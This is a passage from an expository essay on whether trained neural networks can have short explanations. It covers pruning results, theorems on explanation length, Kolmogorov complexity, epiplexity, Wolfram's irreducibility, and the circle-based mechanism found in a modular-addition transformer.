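| 30% of parameters deleted | 76.5% | 1,819 |
| 50% deleted | 75.9% | 2,193 |
| 70% deleted | 75.0% | 3,073 |
| 90% deleted | 72.6% | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 76.5% | 2,093 |

Deleting 90% of the parameters lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points, but it changed the label the networks usually gave to 10% of the images, or about 5,000. Some of these changes are noise. Rounding to 16 bits had almost no effect on accuracy and still changed about 2,000 labels, probably because the networks were almost evenly split on those images to begin with. Noise of this kind doesn't account for the other 3,000 or so changes after heavy pruning.

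The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine a sample of 1,230 images. Of the affected images, 44% required telling apart very similar things, such as a rock crab and a fiddler crab, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Both figures were 9% for the other images. So pruning removes some knowledge of fine distinctions, but it may also remove some of what the network learned from mistakes in the data.

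We would expect this if many rarely useful rules take up most of the space. A short account that reproduces 95% of a model's accuracy could therefore be missing exactly the unusual cases that someone would want to consult it about.

Facts also seem to be fragile. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models to hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost none of that knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. Sukthanker and Cameron's model kept nearly all of its mathematical ability at about 2 bits per parameter, but their method repairs the model after rounding and Allen-Zhu and Li's didn't, so the results aren't directly comparable. A model that held 3.6 bits of memorised text per parameter would still have to lose some of it when stored at 2 bits per parameter, because the file would be too small to hold it all.

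It would help to know which parameters hold facts and which do more general work. Li assumes that a model's parameters can be divided into shares for facts, procedures and language, but does not locate these shares. Morris and colleagues separate memorised from general knowledge by counting bits. They count as memorised whatever a model predicts better than a larger model trained on much more text. They found that models memorise their training text until they are full, and start doing better on new text only when there is more training text than they can hold. This may be because a full model can make room only by replacing separate memories with patterns that many of them share. The finding gives some support to the hope that models contain general rules, but it doesn't show how many rules there are or whether anyone could read them.

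### Is a smaller network more readable?

Frankle and Bau tested whether the parameters that pruning removes are only clutter hiding a simple mechanism. Their method compares each unit in a network with a large set of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes. Under its fairly lenient standard, a unit counts as a recogniser of grass, for example, if the overlap between the places where it is most active and the places labelled "grass" is more than 5% of the area that the two cover together.

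As parameters were deleted, the number of recognisable units among the last 2,048 never rose. It stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the parameters were left, then gradually declined along with the network's accuracy. In Frankle and Bau's summary, the number hardly fell until more than 90% of the parameters were gone. With 89% deleted, nearly 80% of the units that had been recognisable still were, and about 70% of those responded to the same thing as before.

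So pruning doesn't seem to have exposed anything hidden, at least by this measure. But the measure only counts units that respond to something we have a word for. It doesn't test whether a person can follow how the network gets from those units to an answer. Having fewer connections to trace ought to help a little, but a ResNet-50 pruned to 10% of its 25 million connections still has 2.5 million.

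Quantization helps a reader even less, because it leaves every connection in place. A distilled model is a new network, which someone would have to study from scratch.

### Why the smallest network may not be the shortest account

The network that learned the law of fall approximates the curve with a chain of straight segments. Any chain that is equally accurate needs at least about 700 segments, which means about 2,100 parameters. Pruning or retraining therefore can't produce a smaller network of this kind with the same accuracy, although the formula needs only one measured number.

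The limit applies only to one kind of description, as with the compression program and the digits of π. The same is true of the results for language models. Sukthanker and Cameron's 3.74-gigabyte file holds about 1.2 million pages of information, which is enough, with a short program to run it, to score 94.8% on MATH-500. This doesn't rule out a completely different kind of description that could do the same in a thousand pages.

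Lillicrap and Kording's claim that compressed networks are still large and unreadable therefore holds. The claim that compression has stopped no longer does, because models of a fixed size are still getting better at reasoning. There is a firmer limit only where the information is random by design. A list of 20 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's fictional people, at 48 bits each, almost certainly needs about 120 megabytes, or 40,000 pages, in any form, because knowing about one person doesn't help predict another.

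## What do the proofs about the length of explanations show?

Compressing a network can show that a shorter description exists but can't rule one out. Lillicrap and Kording wanted researchers to look for a proof that trained networks can't be understood, if that is the case. Researchers have now proved several theorems about how short an explanation of an AI model can be. Most of the proofs are simple, and the theorems are easy to overinterpret.

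### Exact explanations

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f, which assigns an output to every input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. Rao measures each function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, written K(f) and K(g).

By Rao's complexity gap theorem, a model f and an explanation g must give different outputs for at least one input if the Kolmogorov complexity of g, K(g), is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant. This follows almost immediately from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). An exact explanation therefore can't have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model.

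The size of the parameter file is only an upper limit on K(f). If K(f) were close to that limit, the theorem would rule out a short exact account. Rao derives an upper limit of this kind for neural networks, but then treats it as the actual complexity in a later theorem.

K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes what a network computes, can be far smaller than the network itself. Before training, a network's parameters are usually random numbers that a computer generates from a short seed, so a program of a few lines can produce billions of them. The training code, the data and the seed together also specify the trained network, if the computer does the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. A Go network that learns only by playing against itself needs no data beyond the rules of the game. If the whole program for training and running it had 100,000 characters, K(f) would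 be at most about 800,000 bits, whether the network had a million parameters or a trillion. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so that program counts as a short description of the network, but it would be a terrible explanation because anyone who wanted to know the network's next move would have to repeat the entire training.

This approach doesn't help with most language models, because their training data are much larger than their parameters. The shortest exact description anyone has of such a model is a losslessly compressed version of its parameter file, and nobody knows how much shorter K(f) is.

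### Explaining one region at a time

Rao also considers local explanations, which only need to be right near a particular input. A local explanation never has to be more complex than an equally accurate global one, because a global explanation also works near every input.

An explanation that covers only a small range of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers them all. Rao's example is a function whose output changes at a limited rate. For instance, in the first three seconds of a fall, the distance a ball has fallen changes by at most 29.4 metres per second. Near any given moment, we could replace the function with one number, which would stay within 10 centimetres of the true distance for at least 3.4 milliseconds before and after. Covering all three seconds this way takes 441 numbers. If a function had ten inputs and we had to divide the range of each into 441 pieces, we would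 need more than 10^26 numbers.

These lengths are for one method, and other methods may give far shorter explanations. The formula s = ½gt² covers the same three seconds in one line. The law of fall is also a counterexample to Rao's claim that any short explanation of any function of this kind has a minimum error, because a very short program computes the law exactly.

Rao's estimate for local explanations also has a gap. It says that their length grows only with the logarithm of the size of the region they cover. This is right for regions so small that one number is enough. For larger regions, Rao imagines a program that returns a suitable number for each part of the region, but does not count the bits needed to store those numbers.

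Some local explanations are short only because they tell us very little. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave, given what we already assume about it. They show that many popular methods fail this test for complex models. One of these methods reports the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. If we know only that a ball is falling at 19.6 metres per second after two seconds, we can't say where it will be half a second later unless we also know how quickly its speed can change. Günther and colleagues find that the same methods become informative when we can assume that the model is simple, for instance that its gradients and curvature are low. So a short local explanation may depend on a fact about the whole model that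 someone has to establish separately.

### Four conditions that conflict

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) also consider the environment in which a model operates. They prove what they call a quadrilemma, in which four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

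They replace "people can interpret it" with "it is short", because nobody can read or remember a very long text. An explanation is completely faithful if a computer program, chosen in advance, can use it to calculate the probability the model gives to any output, as precisely as anyone likes. For an input x and an output y, their inequality is:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

- Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after receiving x. The first term is therefore the model's loss, in bits, which goes up by one bit each time the probability halves.
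- ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits.
- 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) is the small cost of marking where the explanation ends. For a page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, it is about 29 bits.
- C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y.
- c is a constant that depends on the programming language and on the program that interprets the explanation, but not on the model, the input or the output.

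Suzuki and Wang then average both sides over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment. They measure the environment's complexity by the average of C(y | x). If this average is large, either the model's average loss or the explanation's average length must be large.

The proof turns the explanation into a program. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of ½, and "dog" and "fox" a probability of ¼ each. We can lay these outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "cat" covers 0 to 0.5, "dog" 0.5 to 0.75, and "fox" 0.75 to 1. Every binary fraction that begins with 0.10 lies in the stretch for "dog", so the digits 10 are enough to identify "dog". More likely outputs get shorter codes. An output with a probability of one in a thousand needs about ten digits, and Suzuki and Wang's method adds at most four.

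A completely faithful explanation lets anyone calculate the probabilities and so decode the digits. Together, the explanation, the code for y and a fixed decoding program therefore form a program that turns x into y. This program can't be shorter than C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that does this.

### Coin flips and tables of answers

Suppose that the correct output is always a fresh record of 1,000 coin flips. Almost every such record has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so by Suzuki and Wang's measure this is a complex environment. The best possible model gives every record the same probability, so its loss is 1,000 bits. The loss cancels out the complexity, so the inequality puts no lower limit on the length of the explanation. "All records are equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation of this model. The quadrilemma still holds, but only because a loss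 of 1,000 bits counts as poor performance, even though no model could do better. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nothing follows about the explanation if we count only the complexity that comes from chance.

Now suppose the correct output is always the same record of a million coin flips. A model that has learned the record gives it probability 1, so the loss is zero. The explanation must be about a million bits long, because anyone who had it could print the record. Suzuki and Wang use a similar example to show that an environment's complexity can exceed the unavoidable loss by any amount.

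But this lower limit almost disappears if we split the record into single flips. Each input is now a number from one to a million, and the correct output is the flip at that position. The model has learned the same table, but each output is only one bit. A program can always contain the output it has to print, so C(y | x) is at most slightly more than the length of y. The inequality therefore sets almost no minimum length for the explanation, although an exact account of the whole table still needs about a million bits.

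The same is true of a chatbot. If none of its answers is longer than a page, the inequality can't require much more than a page of explanation. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation needed for any single input, but that still gives a minimum of only about a page.

The parameters of the 27-billion-parameter model in Willison's example take up about 445 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take more than a century. They are right that the parameters are a completely faithful explanation that nobody can read, but their theorem doesn't show that a faithful explanation has to be anywhere near that long.

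The same proof gives a stronger result when applied to many answers at once. If one explanation covers the whole model, the explanation and the codes for all the answers form a program that answers a whole list of questions. The explanation must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program for all the answers, minus the model's total loss on them. For the table of flips, this minimum is again a million bits. For Allen-Zhu and Li's 20 million fictional people, it is 120 megabytes, the same as simple counting gives.

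Nobody knows how large this difference is for a language model. It would be small if a short program could produce equally good text. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no such program exists, since computers generated text poorly until models became very large. They say that calculation can't confirm this hypothesis.

### Counting everything the explanation needs

An explanation can seem shorter than it is. Suppose someone explains an image recogniser by saying that it answers "cat" when a photograph shows pointed ears and whiskers. To apply this explanation to a photograph, we would also need a program to find them in a grid of brightness values, and that program might itself be a large network.

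*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, counts everything needed to use and check an explanation as part of it. These parts include decoders and adapters that connect the explanation to the real inputs and outputs, selectors that determine which local explanation applies, corrections for cases the explanation gets wrong, and a certificate for checking the result. The theorem covers explanations that are exact for a finite list of inputs and outputs and that people can check without the original model. Such an explanation, including these parts, can't be much shorter than the shortest program that gives the same outputs, because anyone could turn it into such a program.

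The corrections alone can take a lot of space. Suppose a short rule agrees with an image recogniser on 95% of images, and the recogniser has 1,000 possible labels. Recording which images are exceptions, and the label for each, takes about 0.78 bits per image on average. That is less than two pages for 50,000 images, but about 33,000 pages for a billion. The list can be much shorter if the exceptions follow a pattern. The paper similarly concludes that local and approximate explanations save space only if the selectors, adapters or lists of exceptions are simple. Its experiments on a variety of models showed large gaps between the visible explanation and the full package.

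Some accounts pass this test easily. The falling-ball network we built directly from the formula has evenly spaced bends, so a few lines of code can reproduce all its parameters without corrections.

This way of counting is right for someone who wants to replace a model with its explanation, but it is too strict for an explanation meant for people, who already know what ears look like. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, what the reader already knows is part of the program that interprets the explanation. Their constant c is negative, and in their proof it subtracts three times the length of that program. If the program contained as much knowledge as a person has, c could easily outweigh the other terms on the right-hand side. So the theorem doesn't rule out a short book for a well-informed reader, at least where the reader and the model have the same knowledge. It is more of an obstacle where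 the model has knowledge that no reader has, which is often where an account would be most useful.

### Why nobody can prove that a particular network is complex

Even when an object has no short description, we usually can't prove that it has none. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed this in the 1970s for formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. For every formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number N such that the system can't prove of any specific object that its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than N.

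Suppose a program for checking proofs in some system has 10,000 characters. We could add a few lines that make it search every possible proof, in order of length, for one showing that some object has a complexity of more than a million bits, and then print that object. The whole program might have 10,100 characters, or 80,800 bits. If it ever printed an object, that object's complexity would be at most 80,800 bits, because this program produces it. But the system would have proved that the complexity is more than a million bits. So a system that proves only true statements can't contain such a proof.

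The same reasoning works for any number noticeably above 80,800. The limit depends on the length of the proof checker, not the size of the object. In this system, nobody could prove that the 445-billion-bit parameter file needs a program longer than about three and a half pages. Someone could add the claim as a new axiom, but that would assume what they wanted to prove.

This is strange, because almost all long sequences are complex. Someone who flips a coin a million times can therefore be practically certain that no program much shorter than the record of the flips could produce it. That certainty comes from knowing how the record was made, not from a proof about that particular record. We have the same kind of certainty about Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, but not about a model trained on internet text.

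So the proof that Lillicrap and Kording would like can't show that a particular large network has a very high Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers can still prove limits for restricted kinds of description, for example that it takes at least about 700 straight segments to follow the curve of the falling ball. They could also, in principle, prove that no short program reproduces a network within a fixed number of steps, by running every short program for that many steps.

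### What a small error can save

Allowing a tiny error can sometimes make an account much shorter. For example, a program might answer "yes" to one password, made up of a million random bits, and "no" to everything else. An exact account has to include the password, so it almost certainly needs about a million bits. The account "It always answers no" is only four words long and is wrong about only one input.

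Suzuki and Wang prove something similar for probabilities. They start with a simple probability distribution over infinitely many outputs, then move a tiny amount of probability to an output that takes a very long program to describe. An exact account of the new distribution must identify that output, so it can be as long as we like. But an account that ignores the change is short, and its average loss can be as close as we like to that of the exact account.

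Rao's gap theorem guarantees only that an explanation simpler than the model will disagree with it on at least one input, however much simpler the explanation is. The minimum error that Rao derives is the smallest possible difference between two outputs for a single input, and it doesn't grow with the gap in complexity. The theorem therefore doesn't support Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once, because that conclusion relies on the error becoming significant as the gap grows. Rao also suggests that the EU's AI Act may be contradictory, since it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But people can often interpret an output without an exact account of the whole system.

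In other cases, even a rough account has to be long. Imagine a table of a million random yes-or-no answers. Guessing gets about half of them right. Rao's proof shows that getting more than three-quarters right takes an account of at least about 180,000 bits, or 18% of the table's length. Rao claims that the account must be nearly as long as the table, but that is too strong. An account could list 600,000 of the answers and use whichever answer is more common among the rest, which would get at least 80% right.

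Trained networks presumably lie somewhere between the password checker and the random table, and none of these theorems shows where. Suzuki and Wang leave the length of inexact explanations to future research, and recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use. Researchers have to measure how much a small error saves for each network, as Hooker and colleagues did for pruned image recognisers.

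## How can simple rules produce knowledge that takes many bits to state?

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without using human games. Its trained networks have tens of millions of parameters. But the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, and the training code is short too. It isn't obvious where the rest of the information in the networks came from.

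By Kolmogorov's measure, the trained network contains almost no information beyond the training code, the rules of the game and a random seed. Claude Shannon's older measure gives a similar answer because it counts only uncertainty, and a program that always runs the same way has none.

Neither can be a good measure of knowledge, because both leave out the thousands of hours on specialised chips needed to get from the training code to a network that can judge a position almost at once.

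### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes running time into account. They imagine writing down a body of data, X, in two parts. One part is a program, P, that gives a probability to every possible version of the data. The other is a code for the actual data, based on those probabilities, in which likely data get short codes. The average total length in bits is

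|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E means the average over all the data that might have occurred. The program must finish within a fixed number of steps, T. Among the programs that do, one gives the shortest total. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and the average length of the code that goes with it is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with this much computing power could find, and time-bounded entropy captures whatever still looks random to that observer.

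If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a program that assumes it is fair needs a million bits to encode a million flips. A slightly longer program that includes the 90% probability needs only about 469,000 bits. The epiplexity is therefore tiny, perhaps a few dozen bits, and nearly all the information is random.

The time limit matters a lot for pseudorandom numbers. A good generator turns a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most the length of the seed plus the length of a short program. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers without the time to search for the seed, the output has almost the maximum possible entropy and almost no epiplexity.

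These bits are useless, but on this view a calculation can also produce structure. A short program can play chess perfectly by checking every continuation, but it would not finish within any realistic time limit. The best programs that do finish in time may have to include a lot of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions, although nobody has proved this.

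### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Because a network's file can be far larger than the information the network has learned, they count the bits needed to reproduce its training instead of the bits in the file.

A sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks can use them to transmit data. The sender encodes the first piece using the network's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it. They repeat this for each later piece. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, and the number of bits sent is the sum of the losses along the way. If the receiver had started with the trained network, each piece would have taken only about as many bits as the final loss. The difference between the two totals is an estimate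 of the information in the network. On a graph of the loss during training, it is the area between the curve and the final loss. For instance, if the loss averages 3.4 bits per symbol over a million symbols and ends at 3, the network contains roughly 400,000 bits of information.

This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost immediately. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. But the method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one code length from another when neither is certain to be the shortest possible, and it doesn't guarantee that a program of the resulting length would run within the time limit.

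*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a more rigorous method. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains on data the teacher generates. The receiver needs only the student, and any typical sample from the teacher will train it, so the sender doesn't have to use bits to specify one particular sample. The number of bits needed depends on how far the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%, each flip takes about 0.53 bits instead of one. If they agree, it takes almost none. The receiver can then repeat the student's training without having the teacher.

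Researchers can calculate this number of bits without sending anything, though the calculation takes about 2.33 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. The estimate from the area under the loss curve is usually several times larger, but Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

### One rule, two descriptions

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, all about equally short. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of the kind used for language to look at a row of 64 cells and predict what it would be 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

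| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite value to its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes the opposite value to its left neighbour if it or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour | Low | High |
| 54 | Flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | High | Medium |

The networks learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly. This rule produces small patterns, called gliders, that travel along the row and collide. Someone who knows how gliders move and what happens in each kind of collision can predict a good deal without calculating every step.

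They then trained networks to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others, the looped networks, wrote out 16 rows, each four steps after the last, and could use the earlier rows to work out the later ones. At small computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shortest total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, a looped network did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

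The likely explanation is that networks with little computing power learned more and more about gliders, while the looped network had enough to learn the rule itself and apply it repeatedly. This is inferred from the code lengths, not from tracing what the networks compute. The example is also unusual. Finzi and colleagues expect that, with natural data and realistic computing budgets, more computing will usually reveal more structure rather than a simple rule that replaces it.

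Even so, the experiment shows why a network's size is poor evidence about whether its subject has a short law. Rule 54 fits in one sentence, and a person working at one cell a second could apply it to 64 cells for 64 steps in a little over an hour. But the direct predictors could not apply it in the time available, so the rule doesn't explain how they made their predictions. To explain that, we would have to describe the gliders.

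The gap between knowing the rules and being able to use them is far wider in Go, and it may also be wide for the physical world. A computer might in principle simulate the laws of physics in enough detail to produce the photographs and texts that networks train on, but Finzi and colleagues think no one could build a computer that would do this.

### Knowing more than the author

A short running time is one reason a model may need more knowledge than the process that produced its data. Another is that the model may have to work backwards. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to infer it from those clues. Finzi and colleagues take this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

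They tested the idea by applying rule 30 for four steps to a row of 32 cells and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the network. These data are easy to produce by applying the rule and then deleting some cells. The network had to infer the missing cells from the part of the final row it had already seen. As the number of hidden cells rose, the network's epiplexity increased and the computing it needed grew exponentially, as we would expect if it was trying every possible combination and eliminating those that didn't fit.

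The order of the data matters for the same reason. It is easy to work out the final position of a chess game from its moves, but much harder to infer the moves from the final position. Networks that received the position before the moves had higher epiplexity than networks that received the moves first. After some further training, the position-first networks were no better at chess puzzles, but they were significantly better at judging how far ahead one side was. So epiplexity can reflect knowledge that is useful for other tasks, although Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures only the amount of structure, not whether that structure will help with any particular task.

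### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared three kinds of data: text from the web, records of online chess games, and small greyscale images. They used 5 billion tokens of each, where a token was one character of text or one pixel, and trained networks with up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, mostly because the exact brightness of each pixel is hard to predict.

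The measured epiplexity of images depends on how they are encoded. It rises considerably when another program first replaces small patches of an image with codes from a fixed list, probably because the network no longer has to deal with so much fine detail. A low measurement therefore doesn't mean that pictures have little to teach. In all three cases, structure was only a small fraction of the total information.

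### How much structure is in a trillion tokens of text?

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In such a law, the part of the loss that depends on the data is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens, and B and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For a very large model, the area between the loss curve and the final loss is then

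S = ∫₀ᴰ (B/u^β − B/D^β) du = β/(1 − β) · B · D^(1−β)

Finzi and colleagues write B as D₀^β, but the formula is the same. It gives the epiplexity of D tokens when computing power no longer limits the size of the model. The losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The usual constants for text come from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained hundreds of language models at DeepMind while developing one called Chinchilla. They printed β as 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the more precise value of 0.2849 in comments in the source files of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They also refitted the law to data reconstructed from that paper and got rather different constants. For a trillion tokens, the results are:

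| Constants | B | β | Epiplexity in bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 101 billion | 12.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, more precise | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 90 billion | 11.2 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 71 billion | 8.8 |

The corrected B is five times larger, but the higher β more than offsets this, so the estimate falls by only about a fifth. The constants are still somewhat uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that they shift when researchers fit the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original work's main conclusions hold under three ways of counting the models' parameters.

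At 3,000 characters a page, these estimates come to between 3 and 4 million pages. Estimates from the area under the loss curve are usually several times larger than those from the more rigorous method, so the true figure for networks of this kind may be much lower. But even a fifth of the lowest estimate would fill about 590,000 pages. By the same formulas, the text contains around 2.7 trillion bits of randomness, so structure makes up only about 3% of the total.

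The structure is still small compared with the model. Under the equations of Finzi and colleagues, the optimal model for a budget of 10^25 arithmetic operations has about 1.4 trillion parameters. It would absorb about 80 billion bits of structure, which is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Models can memorise 2 bits or more per parameter. Most of the model's file would therefore be unnecessary if someone found a way to write down only the structure.

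The formula also suggests that ten times as much text would contain between four and five times as much structure. This fits the idea that language has a long tail of rare or weak regularities, which models keep learning as they train on more text. However, we can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether these regularities are separate facts about the world or complicated consequences of a few principles.

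### What the estimates leave open

None of these figures is a proven minimum. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with high epiplexity exist, on the standard assumption in cryptography that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But they prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as some multiple of the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits, the logarithm is about 40. They also don't show that text, or any other particular data, has this much structure.

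A much shorter program might therefore do as well as the network within the same time limit, but we might never find it. *The program is still there* (2026) shows, under the same assumption, that a fast program of about √N bits can produce some N-bit sequences for which no efficient search has a realistic chance of finding even a program of N/2 bits. Roughly speaking, a thousand-bit program could produce a million bits, while every practical search failed to find a program shorter than 500,000 bits. Epiplexity limits the program's running time but not the time needed to find it, so the true epiplexity of a dataset can be far below anything that people or neural networks will ever measure.

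The estimates could also be too low. Data that today's networks can't predict may follow rules they haven't learned, and a better program might be longer because it includes those rules. Epiplexity also doesn't measure readability.

### Wolfram's wild computations

Stephen Wolfram gives a different reason to doubt that trained networks have readable explanations. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to work out what it will do is to carry out every step. The cellular automaton Rule 30 seems to be an example. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that training finds a complicated, typically irreducible computation that happens to give the right answers, rather than building an orderly mechanism. If he is right, we could trace every step of the computation but couldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of why it works.

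His main evidence comes from grids in which every position uses one of two simple rules. He started with an arrangement, changed the rule at a random position, and kept the change if it didn't make the result worse. In one case, the goal was a pattern that would die out after exactly 50 steps. The procedure succeeded easily, but different runs found different solutions, most of which looked jumbled. A person could solve the same problem by using the second rule at a single, well-chosen position, but the random changes usually missed this solution.

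In another example, Wolfram used standard engineering methods to build a grid that calculates rule 30, so that a reader could follow how it worked. It was considerably larger than the smallest grids that do the same thing, which had no obvious organisation. Making a description as short as possible can therefore make it harder to read.

The evidence for Wolfram's broader claim is weaker. Dying out after exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal, with no pattern in the data for a system to discover, and many unrelated tricks could plausibly achieve it. A system that predicts text or recognises animals, by contrast, has to deal with cases it hasn't seen. Most of his examples also learn by random changes to discrete rules, whereas ordinary training calculates which way to move every parameter. He does show a small network trained in the ordinary way whose workings also look complicated, but they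 could still be reducible. He expects these computations to be irreducible but doesn't prove that they are.

Even an irreducible mechanism can have simple behaviour. "The pattern dies after 50 steps" accurately describes what Wolfram's grid does, however messy the steps are. His argument therefore applies much more to accounts of how a network works inside than to accounts of what it does.

But Wolfram thinks every irreducible system also contains pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that this is how physicists can have simple laws for gases despite the chaos of individual molecules. Gliders are one useful pocket, since they let someone predict much of what rule 54 will do without working through every cell. Large networks already show some regularities of this kind, such as smooth training curves. Wolfram doubts that such regularities will necessarily explain how a network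 processes information, but his argument gives no reason to think they never will.

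## Which trained networks have been reduced to a formula or a short program?

Researchers have worked out how a few small trained networks operate, though Wolfram doubts that trained networks generally have readable mechanisms. The best-known example does modular addition, which means it adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, just as three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, but it has only one layer and about 227,000 parameters.

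### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Each number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. A sum above 113 goes past the starting point and lands at the same angle as its remainder after division by 113.

The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 7, where 5 + 4 is 2. With a frequency of 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.43 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.14 degrees and 4 is at 205.71. The angles add up to 462.86 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.86 degrees, the position of 2.

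The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, which are the cosine and sine for 2.

The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others:

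| Answer c | Score with frequency 1 | Score with frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so wrong answers that score well on one circle tend to score badly on the other. This increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter even more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency would give the runner-up a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

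Adding the strength of each wave completes this account. It fits on one line and contains ten numbers: five frequencies and five strengths.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by altering the network to match it. When they replaced the network's scores with the ten-number formula, the loss on questions outside the training data fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, presumably because the formula left out some noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

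Of the network's 512 internal units, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their expressions raised the loss by only 3%. The units feed into the scores mainly along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. With those directions removed, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

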